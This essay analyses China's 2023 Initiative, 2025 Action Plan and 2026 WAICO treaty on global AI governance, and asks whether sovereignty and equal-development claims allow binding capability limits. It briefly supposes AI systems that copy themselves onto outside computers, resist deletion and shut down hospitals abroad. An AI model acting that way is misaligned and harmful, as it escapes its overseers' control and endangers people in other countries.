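# Sovereignty and development in China's proposals for global AI governance, and the room they leave for binding limits

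## The three documents and the meaning of a binding capability limit

China has set out its position on international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in three main documents: the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and the July 2026 treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In each, China addresses the risks of AI and also claims that states have sovereign authority over their own territory and laws, free of outside interference. It also claims that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that the United Nations should be the main place where governments make global rules on AI.

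Pressure for harder rules has since grown, partly from inside the industry. *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a review by Germany's internet domain registry, DENIC, reports that 1,384 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A binding international cap on AI capabilities would go further than anything governments have agreed so far. Would China's three claims permit such a cap? If so, who could set it, and would it have to apply to every state alike?

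### From a speech to a treaty

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, the Beijing summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme. The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) as a set of proposals on "the development, security and governance of AI" and a blueprint for later international rule-making.

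The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has three paragraphs of preamble and eleven of proposals in its full English text. China calls on "all countries", and also welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals. The proposals cover respect for the sovereignty of countries that buy AI products, a common fight against misuse by terrorists and criminals, testing based on risk levels, privacy, non-discrimination and ethics. In one paragraph, China asserts "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing it. In the last, it supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China words the proposals mildly, introducing them with "we would like to suggest the following" and starting nearly every one with "we should".

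Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General. Zhang (2023), *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, transmits the Initiative "for your reference" and asks the UN to circulate it as a document of the General Assembly. The UN did so on 30 October under the number A/78/565. The number marks it as a document of the Assembly's seventy-eighth session, and a member state can have a letter circulated this way without a vote. An adopted resolution would have "RES" in its number.

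The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) came out in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It names as its publishers the World AI Conference, which China holds there every year, and the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance held alongside it. It lists no states that endorsed it. The plan addresses "all parties", from governments and international organisations to individual citizens, which is a wider audience than in 2023.

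Most of the Plan's thirteen points concern building and spreading AI. They cover innovation, industrial uses, computing infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy, technical standards and adoption by public services. Safety gets its own heading only at point ten, after nine points on expanding AI. There the Plan proposes risk assessment, tiered management and sharing information about threats. Point eleven makes the UN "the main channel". Point twelve covers capacity building, meaning training, equipment, data and shared technology for countries that lack them, and point thirteen encourages exchanges among companies, think tanks and regulators. The headings are only a rough guide to emphasis, since safety also comes up under standards, open-source software and public services.

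On the same day, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported, Premier Li Qiang proposed an organisation for global cooperation on AI. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, presented the proposal as a response to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, among which China counts itself. A little under a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the Agreement in Shanghai, turning the proposal into a treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the result as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the signatories, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. No Western state joined, and the nine-page treaty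 gives no role to companies or civil society, as DENIC notes, so the text addressed only governments, a narrower group than before, once it had legal force.

On 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania also signed, and by the end of August the total was 38. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. The decision, reprinted in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence of approval. It contains no reservation, which would have exempted China from part of the treaty.

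### Which of these can bind a state

A political statement is a government's public account of what it wants or intends. Other governments can quote it in an argument but cannot enforce it, and the government that made it may change its mind. International law has a narrow exception. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the declarations showed an intention to be bound. The Initiative and the Action Plan are both political statements, and neither comes near that standard. "We would like to suggest" does not commit China to anything, and most of the sentences concern what countries in general should do, with very little about what China itself will do.

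A General Assembly resolution has the agreement of many states, by vote or by consensus, but under the UN Charter it is a recommendation, except on the UN's internal affairs, such as each member's share of the budget. The Security Council can issue binding decisions on matters of peace and security. Unlike a speech, an Assembly resolution can create bodies. In August 2025, Resolution 79/325 set the terms for an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A series of resolutions can also serve as evidence that states accept a rule as customary law, which grows out of consistent practice that states regard as obligatory.

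This has not got far on AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, judges that the UN's current initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The example of cybersecurity suggests that this could last for years. In 2015, states adopted eleven voluntary norms for their conduct in cyberspace. At a UN meeting in July 2026, they were still arguing over whether to carry out those norms or draft a binding convention, according to DENIC.

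States usually bind themselves through treaties, which are written agreements under international law that the parties must perform in good faith. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, and consent usually takes two steps. The state first signs, which shows that it intends to join and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force for them.

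Many states can sign a treaty before they are bound by it. The UN treaty on marine life in the high seas needed 60 ratifications to take effect and reached that number in September 2025, according to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). When it took effect in January 2026, it had 145 signatories and 83 parties, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute, so at least 62 states had signed without yet being bound. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but by Magliveras's count in August 2026, no state had ratified it.

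WAICO's founders set a much lower threshold. Magliveras explains that under Article 15 the Agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson on 9 November as saying that China was the first to ratify, so two more ratifications were needed. The spokesperson also referred to 38 "founding members", but the other 37 had signed and were not yet parties in law.

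A treaty in force binds its parties only to what they have promised in it, and a treaty that sets up an organisation may oblige them to little beyond paying their dues and following its voting rules. Chinese officials seem keen for prospective members to see WAICO in that light. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a dispatch published by the state news agency Xinhua three days after the signing, described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and added that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development. That sentence is probably meant to reassure governments that they are not signing up to a regulator, although the word "unnecessary" leaves room for necessary constraints.

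### What a binding capability limit is

A binding capability limit is a rule of international law that obliges states to prevent anyone from building or releasing AI systems beyond a stated level or with a named dangerous ability. Company pledges and summit declarations are not binding in this sense. Neither are export controls, the mainly American restrictions on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models abroad, because they are one country's own law and the countries they affect never agreed to them. Rules about use, such as a duty to label AI-made pictures or a ban on police face recognition, are not capability limits because they don't restrict what developers can build. Private companies build most AI systems, so a state would have to carry out a limit by passing laws for its own developers, and would answer to the other parties if it failed.

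Such a limit can take three forms. An *ability ban* prohibits systems that can do a specified thing, such as give an untrained person working instructions for a pandemic virus, or copy themselves to outside computers and resist deletion. A *ceiling* sets a maximum on some measure, such as a score on agreed tests or the amount of computation used in training (training compute). A *conditional halt* lets developers work up to a given point, then requires them to stop until the system passes a safety test. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the system is safe enough to continue, whereas an ability ban requires someone to show that a system is dangerous.

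Whichever form governments chose, they would need a threshold. Without one, two states can accept the same rule and disagree in good faith about whether a particular system breaks it. Almost everyone can agree on the aim of "safe and controllable" AI, but it gives an inspector nothing to measure. Training compute is the easiest quantity to write into law. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although crossing that line brings extra duties and no ban. Developers know the figure before they start training. This matters because, as the UN's scientific panel pointed out in its first report, in July 2026, it may be too late to act on a danger by the time evidence of it exists. But compute is only a stand-in for ability. As training methods improve, the same amount of compute yields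 a more capable system, so a fixed ceiling allows more capable systems each year. Tests measure ability more directly, but the system has to be built first. A conditional halt also needs two thresholds, one for when the stop begins and another for what counts as passing.

States also need a way to check on one another. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a kind of ability ban, covering a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Even a clear numerical limit needs an agreed method of measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from distant seismographs. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on measurement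 at the test sites. For AI, the chips and electricity behind a very large training run are hard to hide completely, but checking whether a finished model has a forbidden ability requires running and testing it. To allow this, a government or company must give outsiders some access to something it may regard as a state or commercial secret.

A binding limit also needs a consequence for breach, or a state that cheats gains an advantage over those that comply. In existing treaties, consequences range from suspended voting rights to referral to the Security Council, where China, the United States and three other powers hold vetoes. International aviation uses a method close in form to the conditional halt. An aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness to fly between countries, and a state may turn away one whose certificate falls short of the agreed minimum. The equivalent for AI would be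 to deny access to chips, cloud computing or markets to a state that breaks the limit. In the Initiative, China opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. On its face, "unilateral" does not cover a penalty that every party accepted in advance by treaty, but that reading is much harder to defend when the penalty falls on a state that never joined.

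## What national sovereignty means in the texts

Whether a state could fairly be penalized under an AI treaty it has not joined depends on what sovereignty protects. China has used the word for four different claims, and only two of them conflict with a limit on AI capabilities.

### Four claims

The *local-law claim* is that a firm offering an AI service in another country must obey that country's law. In the official English text of the Initiative, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, suppliers should "strictly abide by their laws when providing them with AI products and services". In the Chinese original, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, suppliers must also "accept the jurisdiction of other countries' laws" (接受他国法律管辖), a phrase missing from the English. That phrase prevents a company that usually obeys a country's law from arguing, when a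 regulator fines it, that the regulator has no authority over a firm without an office there.

The *non-interference claim* concerns the use of AI across borders. China opposes using AI to sway public opinion, to spread disinformation, or to intervene in "other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order". The Chinese text is again more pointed than the English, condemning the use of "AI technological advantages" (人工智能技术优势) for such ends. This suggests that the drafters had in mind the countries ahead in AI, which in 2023 meant above all the United States. "Social order" is also a very broad term. A foreign chatbot that helped people organise a strike could disturb it even if everything the chatbot said was true.

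Under the *own-rules claim*, each state may decide how to regulate AI at home. The plainest wording China has supported is in the Shanghai Declaration, which came out of the World AI Conference in July 2024. It encourages governments to write their AI policies and laws "based on their own national conditions". "National conditions" (国情) is a stock phrase that Chinese officials have long used to explain why China does not copy foreign institutions. The Initiative has a softer version, "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".

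The *no-imposition claim* is about who decides. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July, states it most directly, saying that "no country should unilaterally impose rules on others". The same sentence rejects governance by private companies and by a "small circle" of states, but not by a body in which every state has a seat. To protect individual states in such a body, China asks in the Initiative for "consensus-based decision-making" (协商一致), which in diplomatic practice usually means that a decision passes only if no state formally objects. Under that rule, any government could block a cap by objecting, whether it has the most advanced models or none.

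The United States has rejected any global authority over AI more clearly than China has, although Western readers sometimes attribute that position to China. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

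Neither the local-law claim nor the non-interference claim rules out a limit on AI capabilities. A state can use the local-law claim to keep a forbidden system out of its market, but the claim does not cover systems that a foreign company builds and never sells there. Non-interference restricts how AI is used, regardless of how capable the system is.

A state's claim to set its own rules conflicts directly with a binding limit, because a limit is of little use unless it also binds the state most eager to exceed it, though a state may choose to accept a common limit. The claim against imposition affects who sets the limit, who tests whether it has been crossed and who punishes a breach. These two claims remain in the Action Plan, which does not address foreign suppliers or interference. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "respecting national sovereignty" among the guiding principles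 without defining it, and in point eleven pairs sovereignty with "developmental differences".

### From cyber sovereignty to AI agents

All four claims are older than China's AI diplomacy. In 2010 the Chinese government declared in a policy paper that the internet within China's territory falls under Chinese jurisdiction. Xi Jinping extended this principle to all countries in December 2015, at an internet conference in the town of Wuzhen. He said that each country had the right to choose how to develop and regulate its own internet and to take an equal part in governing the internet internationally, and that no country should seek dominance online or meddle in the affairs of others. Chinese officials call this cyber sovereignty.

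China's emphasis on national sovereignty was an answer to the American preference for "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers and civil groups share decisions with governments. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Basu (2026) writes that China had to accept the American arrangement for years. China's own model, which used a "Great Firewall" to censor foreign content, at first attracted little interest abroad.

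In September 2020, a month after the United States expanded a campaign to keep Chinese firms out of telephone networks, app stores and cloud services, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the Global Initiative on Data Security. Its eight points were more concrete than the Wuzhen speech. They called on states not to make their companies bring home data gathered abroad, and not to obtain data held in another state without that state's permission. They also called on suppliers not to build back doors into their products. Cyber sovereignty had mostly concerned what comes into a country over the network. The initiative extended it to the data foreign governments can take out, probably in response to a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data American firms store overseas. The Arab League endorsed a version of the initiative in 2021.

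In July 2026, China sent its position paper to a new permanent UN forum on cyber security. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents "digital sovereignty" as the successor to cyber sovereignty. The new term explicitly covers AI. Under it, states have the right to choose their own path in AI and their own AI products, and "no country should be forced to take sides", presumably between American and Chinese suppliers.

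China had published two more specific texts in Shanghai a few days earlier, on 17 July. One, from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, covers AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks with little direct supervision. It is meant to let agents from different countries and companies recognise one another and work together. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the text as non-binding. In point nine of the Chinese text, the regulator asks for respect for "different countries' governance models and value choices" (不同国家治理模式与价值选择) and wants to avoid "one-way export" (单向输出). In point seven, it asks for the same respect for differing data-protection laws.

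Agents that work across borders still need common ways to identify themselves and exchange messages, and in point two the regulator asks for international standards on these, drawn up with all countries taking part. It seems to want shared technical standards while leaving values to each country. In point six, the regulator goes further and says that agents must never cross a "safety bottom line" (安全底线) or a "red line of human dignity" (人类尊严红线), with no exception for national conditions. But it defines neither line, so in practice each state would decide where they lie. In point one, it also encourages research to move agents from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous collaboration" (自主协同), which would make any such line harder to enforce.

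The other text is an action plan on AI ethics, published under the guidance of the industry ministry. According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan includes risk-based regulation and ethical oversight throughout a system's life, and asks countries to govern in ways that suit their circumstances. Xinhua reported the Chinese phrase as 结合自身实际积极行动, roughly "act vigorously in light of their own circumstances". A government could read that as letting it decide how much to do, as well as how to do it.

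Some Chinese scholars have noticed the tension between national choice and common rules. Backer (2024), in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案*, translated an essay by Lang Ping, who researches national security at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Lang calls each country's AI policy a matter for its own sovereignty, but argues that global governance still needs "a unified standard" (一个统一的标准). CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance*, published by a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defends differing national rules as understandable but warns that global governance "cannot succeed if every country builds an entirely separate rulebook". It proposes interoperability, meaning rules that fit together, though such rules can still differ widely in how powerful a system they allow.

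### Hard cases

A foreign chatbot that breaks local speech law is the easy case, at least on paper, because under the local-law claim the company must comply or leave. China applies this principle at home. Since August 2023 its rules have required chatbots that serve the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and they let the internet regulator have non-compliant foreign services blocked. Other governments act on the same principle. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered blocks on posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, that insulted President Erdoğan.

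The claim works less well for models that anyone can download, which many Chinese developers release. Once people run the model on their own machines, the state has no foreign service to fine or block and can only pursue its own users. This is a nuisance if the model insults the president, but much more serious if it can help someone make a pathogen, because a state that bans such models at home cannot recall one that a foreign company has already published.

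Johanna Costigan discusses Taiwan's plan for its own language model in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the July 2026 conference from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Taiwan is developing the model with government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on mainland data and models. The project closely fits Xi's statement at the conference that AI should not undermine "the cultural uniqueness of other nations", but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it.

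Beijing's position is that Taiwan is a province of China, and that the right to set one's own AI rules belongs to countries. This right therefore protects only governments that China recognises as sovereign, and protects cultures only when they have such a government. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a limit on training compute would be hard to police without its records. Nuclear inspection is a precedent for checking compliance there without agreement on Taiwan's status. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites, under an agreement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan lost its UN seat in 1971.

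Suppose a treaty caps training compute and sends inspectors to read the logs of a large data centre. If the host country has ratified the treaty, the visit is not "unilateral", and the no-imposition claim does not forbid it. Even so, China has proposed something milder. Point twelve of the Action Plan suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", under which, it seems, each country would test systems itself and the others would accept the results. The 2026 position paper calls for global standards for "testing and assessing the risk levels of AI large models", but China does not say who would do the testing.

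National testing keeps foreigners away from a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and from customers' data, but the government with the most to gain from a lenient result may be judging its own work. Training logs are also data held on a state's territory. Under the principles of the 2020 data initiative, an outside body would therefore need the host's permission to take copies away, even if it never sent anyone to the site. Seals and cameras like those the IAEA leaves in nuclear plants could reduce the number of visits, but someone would still have to go in to install them.

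Suppose a company in one state trains a system that copies itself onto computers abroad and shuts down hospitals in a second state. None of the four claims, as China has worded them, quite covers this. The local-law claim applies to suppliers, and nobody supplied the system to the second state. In the English text, China condemns using AI "for the purposes of" interference, which excludes accidents. The position paper forbids states to sabotage one another's critical infrastructure, but sabotage is also deliberate.

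Yet the injured state has lost control over what happens on its own territory, which sovereignty is meant to secure. International law has addressed this problem before. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that were damaging farms in the United States, and declared that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. In 1949 the International Court of Justice stated a broader duty on states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The Rio Declaration on the environment, which China and more than 170 other states adopted in 1992, combines in one principle states' sovereign right to exploit their own resources and their responsibility not to damage the environment beyond their borders.

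In the case of AI, the injured state cannot protect itself by passing stricter laws, because the system never went through its market or its regulators. Blocking traffic at the border comes too late once copies are running inside. The damage could have been reliably prevented only where developers trained and held the system. A state that cares about sovereignty over its own territory therefore has a reason to want binding limits on its neighbour's developers before release, and for some systems before training. The neighbour may invoke its right to choose its own rules, but if states are equal, that right can hardly include choosing the risks that people in other countries must bear.

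Lang points out that the same objective danger may not look like a threat to a country with strong security capabilities, and concludes that a country with enough capability can embrace risk. That may be sound advice for the country that builds the system, but it does little to reassure a neighbour with weaker defences.

Cross-border harm alone does not justify a cap on what AI systems can do, because the legal duty is one of reasonable care. A government that required testing and warned its neighbours might have broken no rule even if a system escaped. The risk of such harm therefore supports duties to assess, warn and contain, but a cap also requires showing that nobody can reliably contain systems above it. If containment works, a state can build such systems without endangering its neighbours, and its claim to set its own rules regains most of its strength. China does not argue from harm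 to limits in the Initiative, the Action Plan or the position paper, although the Initiative describes AI governance as a common task that "bears on the future of humanity".

### Whose control the word protects

Critics think sovereignty serves another purpose in these texts. Basu argues that China governs AI to entrench state control, with individual liberty a lesser concern, and wants the world's rules to reflect its own. On this account, China's AI exports and its diplomacy at the UN are parts of one effort, in which the exports build its material power and the diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate. The earlier campaign for cyber sovereignty is the main precedent. Basu also suggests that a Chinese language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever people used it.

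Chinese content rules could plausibly affect users abroad. They apply only to services for the public in China, but a company that has trained one model to satisfy the regulator may not bother to train another for export. The four claims would do little to stop this. A chatbot that stays silent about protests breaks no law in most countries, and its users would have to show that the silence amounts to manipulation. The wording also gives the critics some support. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan uses the phrase "human rights". In the Initiative, China speaks of "the rights and interests of humanity" (人类权益), which is vaguer and gives individuals nothing to invoke against a government. It does oppose discrimination and the illegal collection of personal data, and in the Action Plan it endorses the UN's Global Digital Compact, which contains human rights commitments.

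Internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to India and Indonesia as well as to Iran and Russia, but Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics rather than China's influence. Basu also doubts that developing countries will adopt China's view wholesale, because many see value in human rights safeguards and prefer to deal with several powers at once.

Many developing countries have their own reasons for wanting to write the rules. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, warns that these countries may become dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. It also insists that governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". A health ministry that has handed over patient records and now pays a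 foreign company for the resulting model has an interest in sovereignty unrelated to censorship. China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) quotes experts who similarly defend digital sovereignty as a way to help close the AI divide, though a state newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what other countries think.

The WAICO signatures are better evidence. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Two months later Brazil and Indonesia had signed, and Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that Ethiopia and Cameroon had too. But a country can join an organisation that promises equipment and training without accepting China's view of information. Brazil's Senate had passed an AI bill in December 2024 that sorts systems by risk, much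 as the European Union does, and joining WAICO did not oblige Brazil to drop that approach.

The dispute over censorship matters most for capability limits when someone has to list the forbidden abilities. A ban on systems that can design pathogens does not affect speech. But researchers who study dangerous capabilities also worry about systems that are extremely good at persuasion, and China already names the manipulation of public opinion as a threat to sovereignty in the Initiative. The researchers and China could both support a treaty ban on "manipulative" systems while understanding the term quite differently, and a government that jails its critics would have an obvious interest in the broader reading.

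## The equal right to develop AI

China claims that every country has an equal right to develop AI. This could be read as ruling out any limit on what a country may build, or as requiring only that the limit be the same for every country. The claim would matter even if governments agreed on which AI systems to forbid, because they would still have to ask whose progress the ban would stop.

### What China wrote in 2023 and left out in 2025

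In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". In the closing paragraph it asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI development and governance. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the United States had required licences for selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, and tightened those rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative.

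The Chinese text of the Initiative opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development or "maliciously" cutting the supply chain. The English omits the word. A government that restricts AI because it honestly fears a disaster is not acting out of malice, so the Chinese wording leaves more room for safety rules. However, Beijing would be unlikely to take a rival's word about its motives, so the qualification helps mainly where China shares the fear.

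The phrase "equal rules" (规则平等) is the most useful in the Initiative for anyone who wants a cap, since a cap that applies to every state is an equal rule.

The 2025 Action Plan does not use the phrases "equal rights" or "we oppose". In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the word "rights" appears only in references to intellectual property and to the "digital and intelligent rights and interests" of women and children. The plan refers instead to bridging the AI divide, helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", and acting to "reduce and remove technology barriers". This milder wording is not a result of translation, since the Chinese text also lacks both "equal rights" (平等权利) and "oppose" (反对) and has the same phrase about barriers (降低和消除技术壁垒). The plan supports an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology (非敏感技术资源), which implies that states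 may hold back sensitive technology, but it does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

The official English version calls AI "an international public good", a stronger claim than the Chinese 也可以是, which the newsletter Sinocism translates as "can also serve as" one. Withholding AI looks wrong in itself if it is already a public good, but if it only could become one, a lot depends on how governments handle it.

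The change of tone probably reflects the document's audience, since the conference addressed it to companies and foreign governments of every kind. China kept its earlier position. Four months later, it submitted the 2023 Initiative to a UN panel on science and technology, and in July 2026 Xi repeated the complaint about obstruction.

### Using AI, building it, and building it at the frontier

"Develop and use" covers three rights that differ greatly in cost. The right to use AI means running systems made by others, as a clinic does when it reads X-rays with foreign software. The right to build AI means training systems or adapting them, for example by retraining a free model on a local language. The right to build at the frontier means training models at or near the highest capability reached so far, which takes many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity.

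Developing countries already press for more than the right to use AI. A July 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General on funding AI capacity building warns that countries without this capacity may end up only consuming AI designed elsewhere or supplying resources for it. *Artificial Intelligence Capacity Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), a Chinese commentary from ai-ethics-and-governance.institute, goes further, saying that every country has the sovereignty to train its own people to develop "original AI capabilities".

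The texts give much less support to a right to build at the frontier. The closest passage in the Action Plan is a call to "jointly explore cutting-edge innovations", which describes a shared project. The equal-rights sentence uses the Chinese verb 发展 (*fazhan*), the word in "economic development". For making AI systems, as in its sentence on military AI, the Initiative uses 研发 (*yanfa*), research and development. The right is therefore closer to a country's right to advance in AI than to a permit for any particular training run, though the English "develop" can mean either. A negotiator could still argue that a country barred from the frontier is not free to advance, but the sentence doesn't settle that question.

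A ceiling on training compute at the level of the largest existing models would restrict only building at the frontier. A ban on a particular ability could also restrict much smaller models. For example, a fairly small model trained on biological data, which a university in a middle-income country could afford to build, might help someone design a pathogen. A ban on that ability would limit the ordinary right to build, though equally for everyone.

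### Chip controls and the charge of overstretching

American export controls affect all three rights, because running AI models for many people also requires advanced chips. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that sellers also need a licence to supply such chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

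Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres, and the department moved against this on 16 November. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Sellers of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass the chips on. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

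EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain kinds of data-centre access. TPP, or total processing performance, is the American measure of computing power, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. If it applies to a customer's whole cluster, and the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed, a cluster just below the threshold would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By this estimate, the rule allows plenty of ordinary AI work but makes frontier training impractical.

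American officials give two reasons for the controls. The rule is meant to "undermine the ability" of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, and Johnson connects it to growing worry about the use of AI in hacking and bioweapon design. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, gave a different reason in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". China's complaint is strongest against this second reason, since a country can keep a lead only if others stay behind.

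The day after the rule came out, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to dealings between others. Guo also accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security. The commerce ministry made the same accusation and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), which uses "generalized" instead of "overstretched". Both words translate 泛化 (*fanhua*), to extend a concept past its proper limits.

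In the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to oppose this overstretching and "placing one country's security over that of others". The objection has some basis in trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a member restrict trade to protect its essential security, but the treaty text ties this to nuclear materials, arms and wartime or similar emergencies. China challenged the chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation was the wrong place to settle questions of national security.

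China's case against a refusal to sell is weak, because a right to develop something does not oblige anyone else to sell the means, and no government has to supply a military rival. But the November rule also regulates what a Malaysian data centre may do for a Chinese customer, which fits the Initiative's word "obstruct" much better than a refusal to sell does. The rule restricts countries other than its target, too. Brazil and Indonesia, both WAICO signatories, now need American approval for chips their own companies want to buy. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that export controls and technology alliances may narrow the policy choices of smaller states and raise their costs.

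The alliances are the current form of the "exclusive groups" mentioned in the Initiative. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led framework on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel and India, and quotes a consultant who sees WAICO as China's answer to it. Malaysia's government has not adopted China's argument. Its trade ministry said it would not let the country "be used to get around export controls", the Associated Press reported.

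China has also used export controls. In October 2025 it announced a licence requirement for foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and chipmaking machines, with case-by-case review for some uses in advanced chips and military AI. It suspended the measure the next month after Xi met President Trump. This weakens Beijing's moral position, but it doesn't make the principle of an equal right to develop AI wrong.

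As Xi worded it, China objects to one country defining the danger alone, putting its own safety first and gaining commercially from the result. A treaty that limited American companies as tightly as Chinese ones would avoid most of this objection. It would still require states to accept that AI capability is a security matter, and Chinese officials might resist that if they expected the definition of a security matter to keep expanding.

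### What China offers developing countries

China has combined its complaint about barriers with offers of help. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, China's resolution on building AI capacity. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that most people, especially in developing countries, did not yet have real access to AI (China Daily, *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits*, 2024). The resolution had 143 co-sponsors, according to the foreign minister's speech *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). The United States also supported it.

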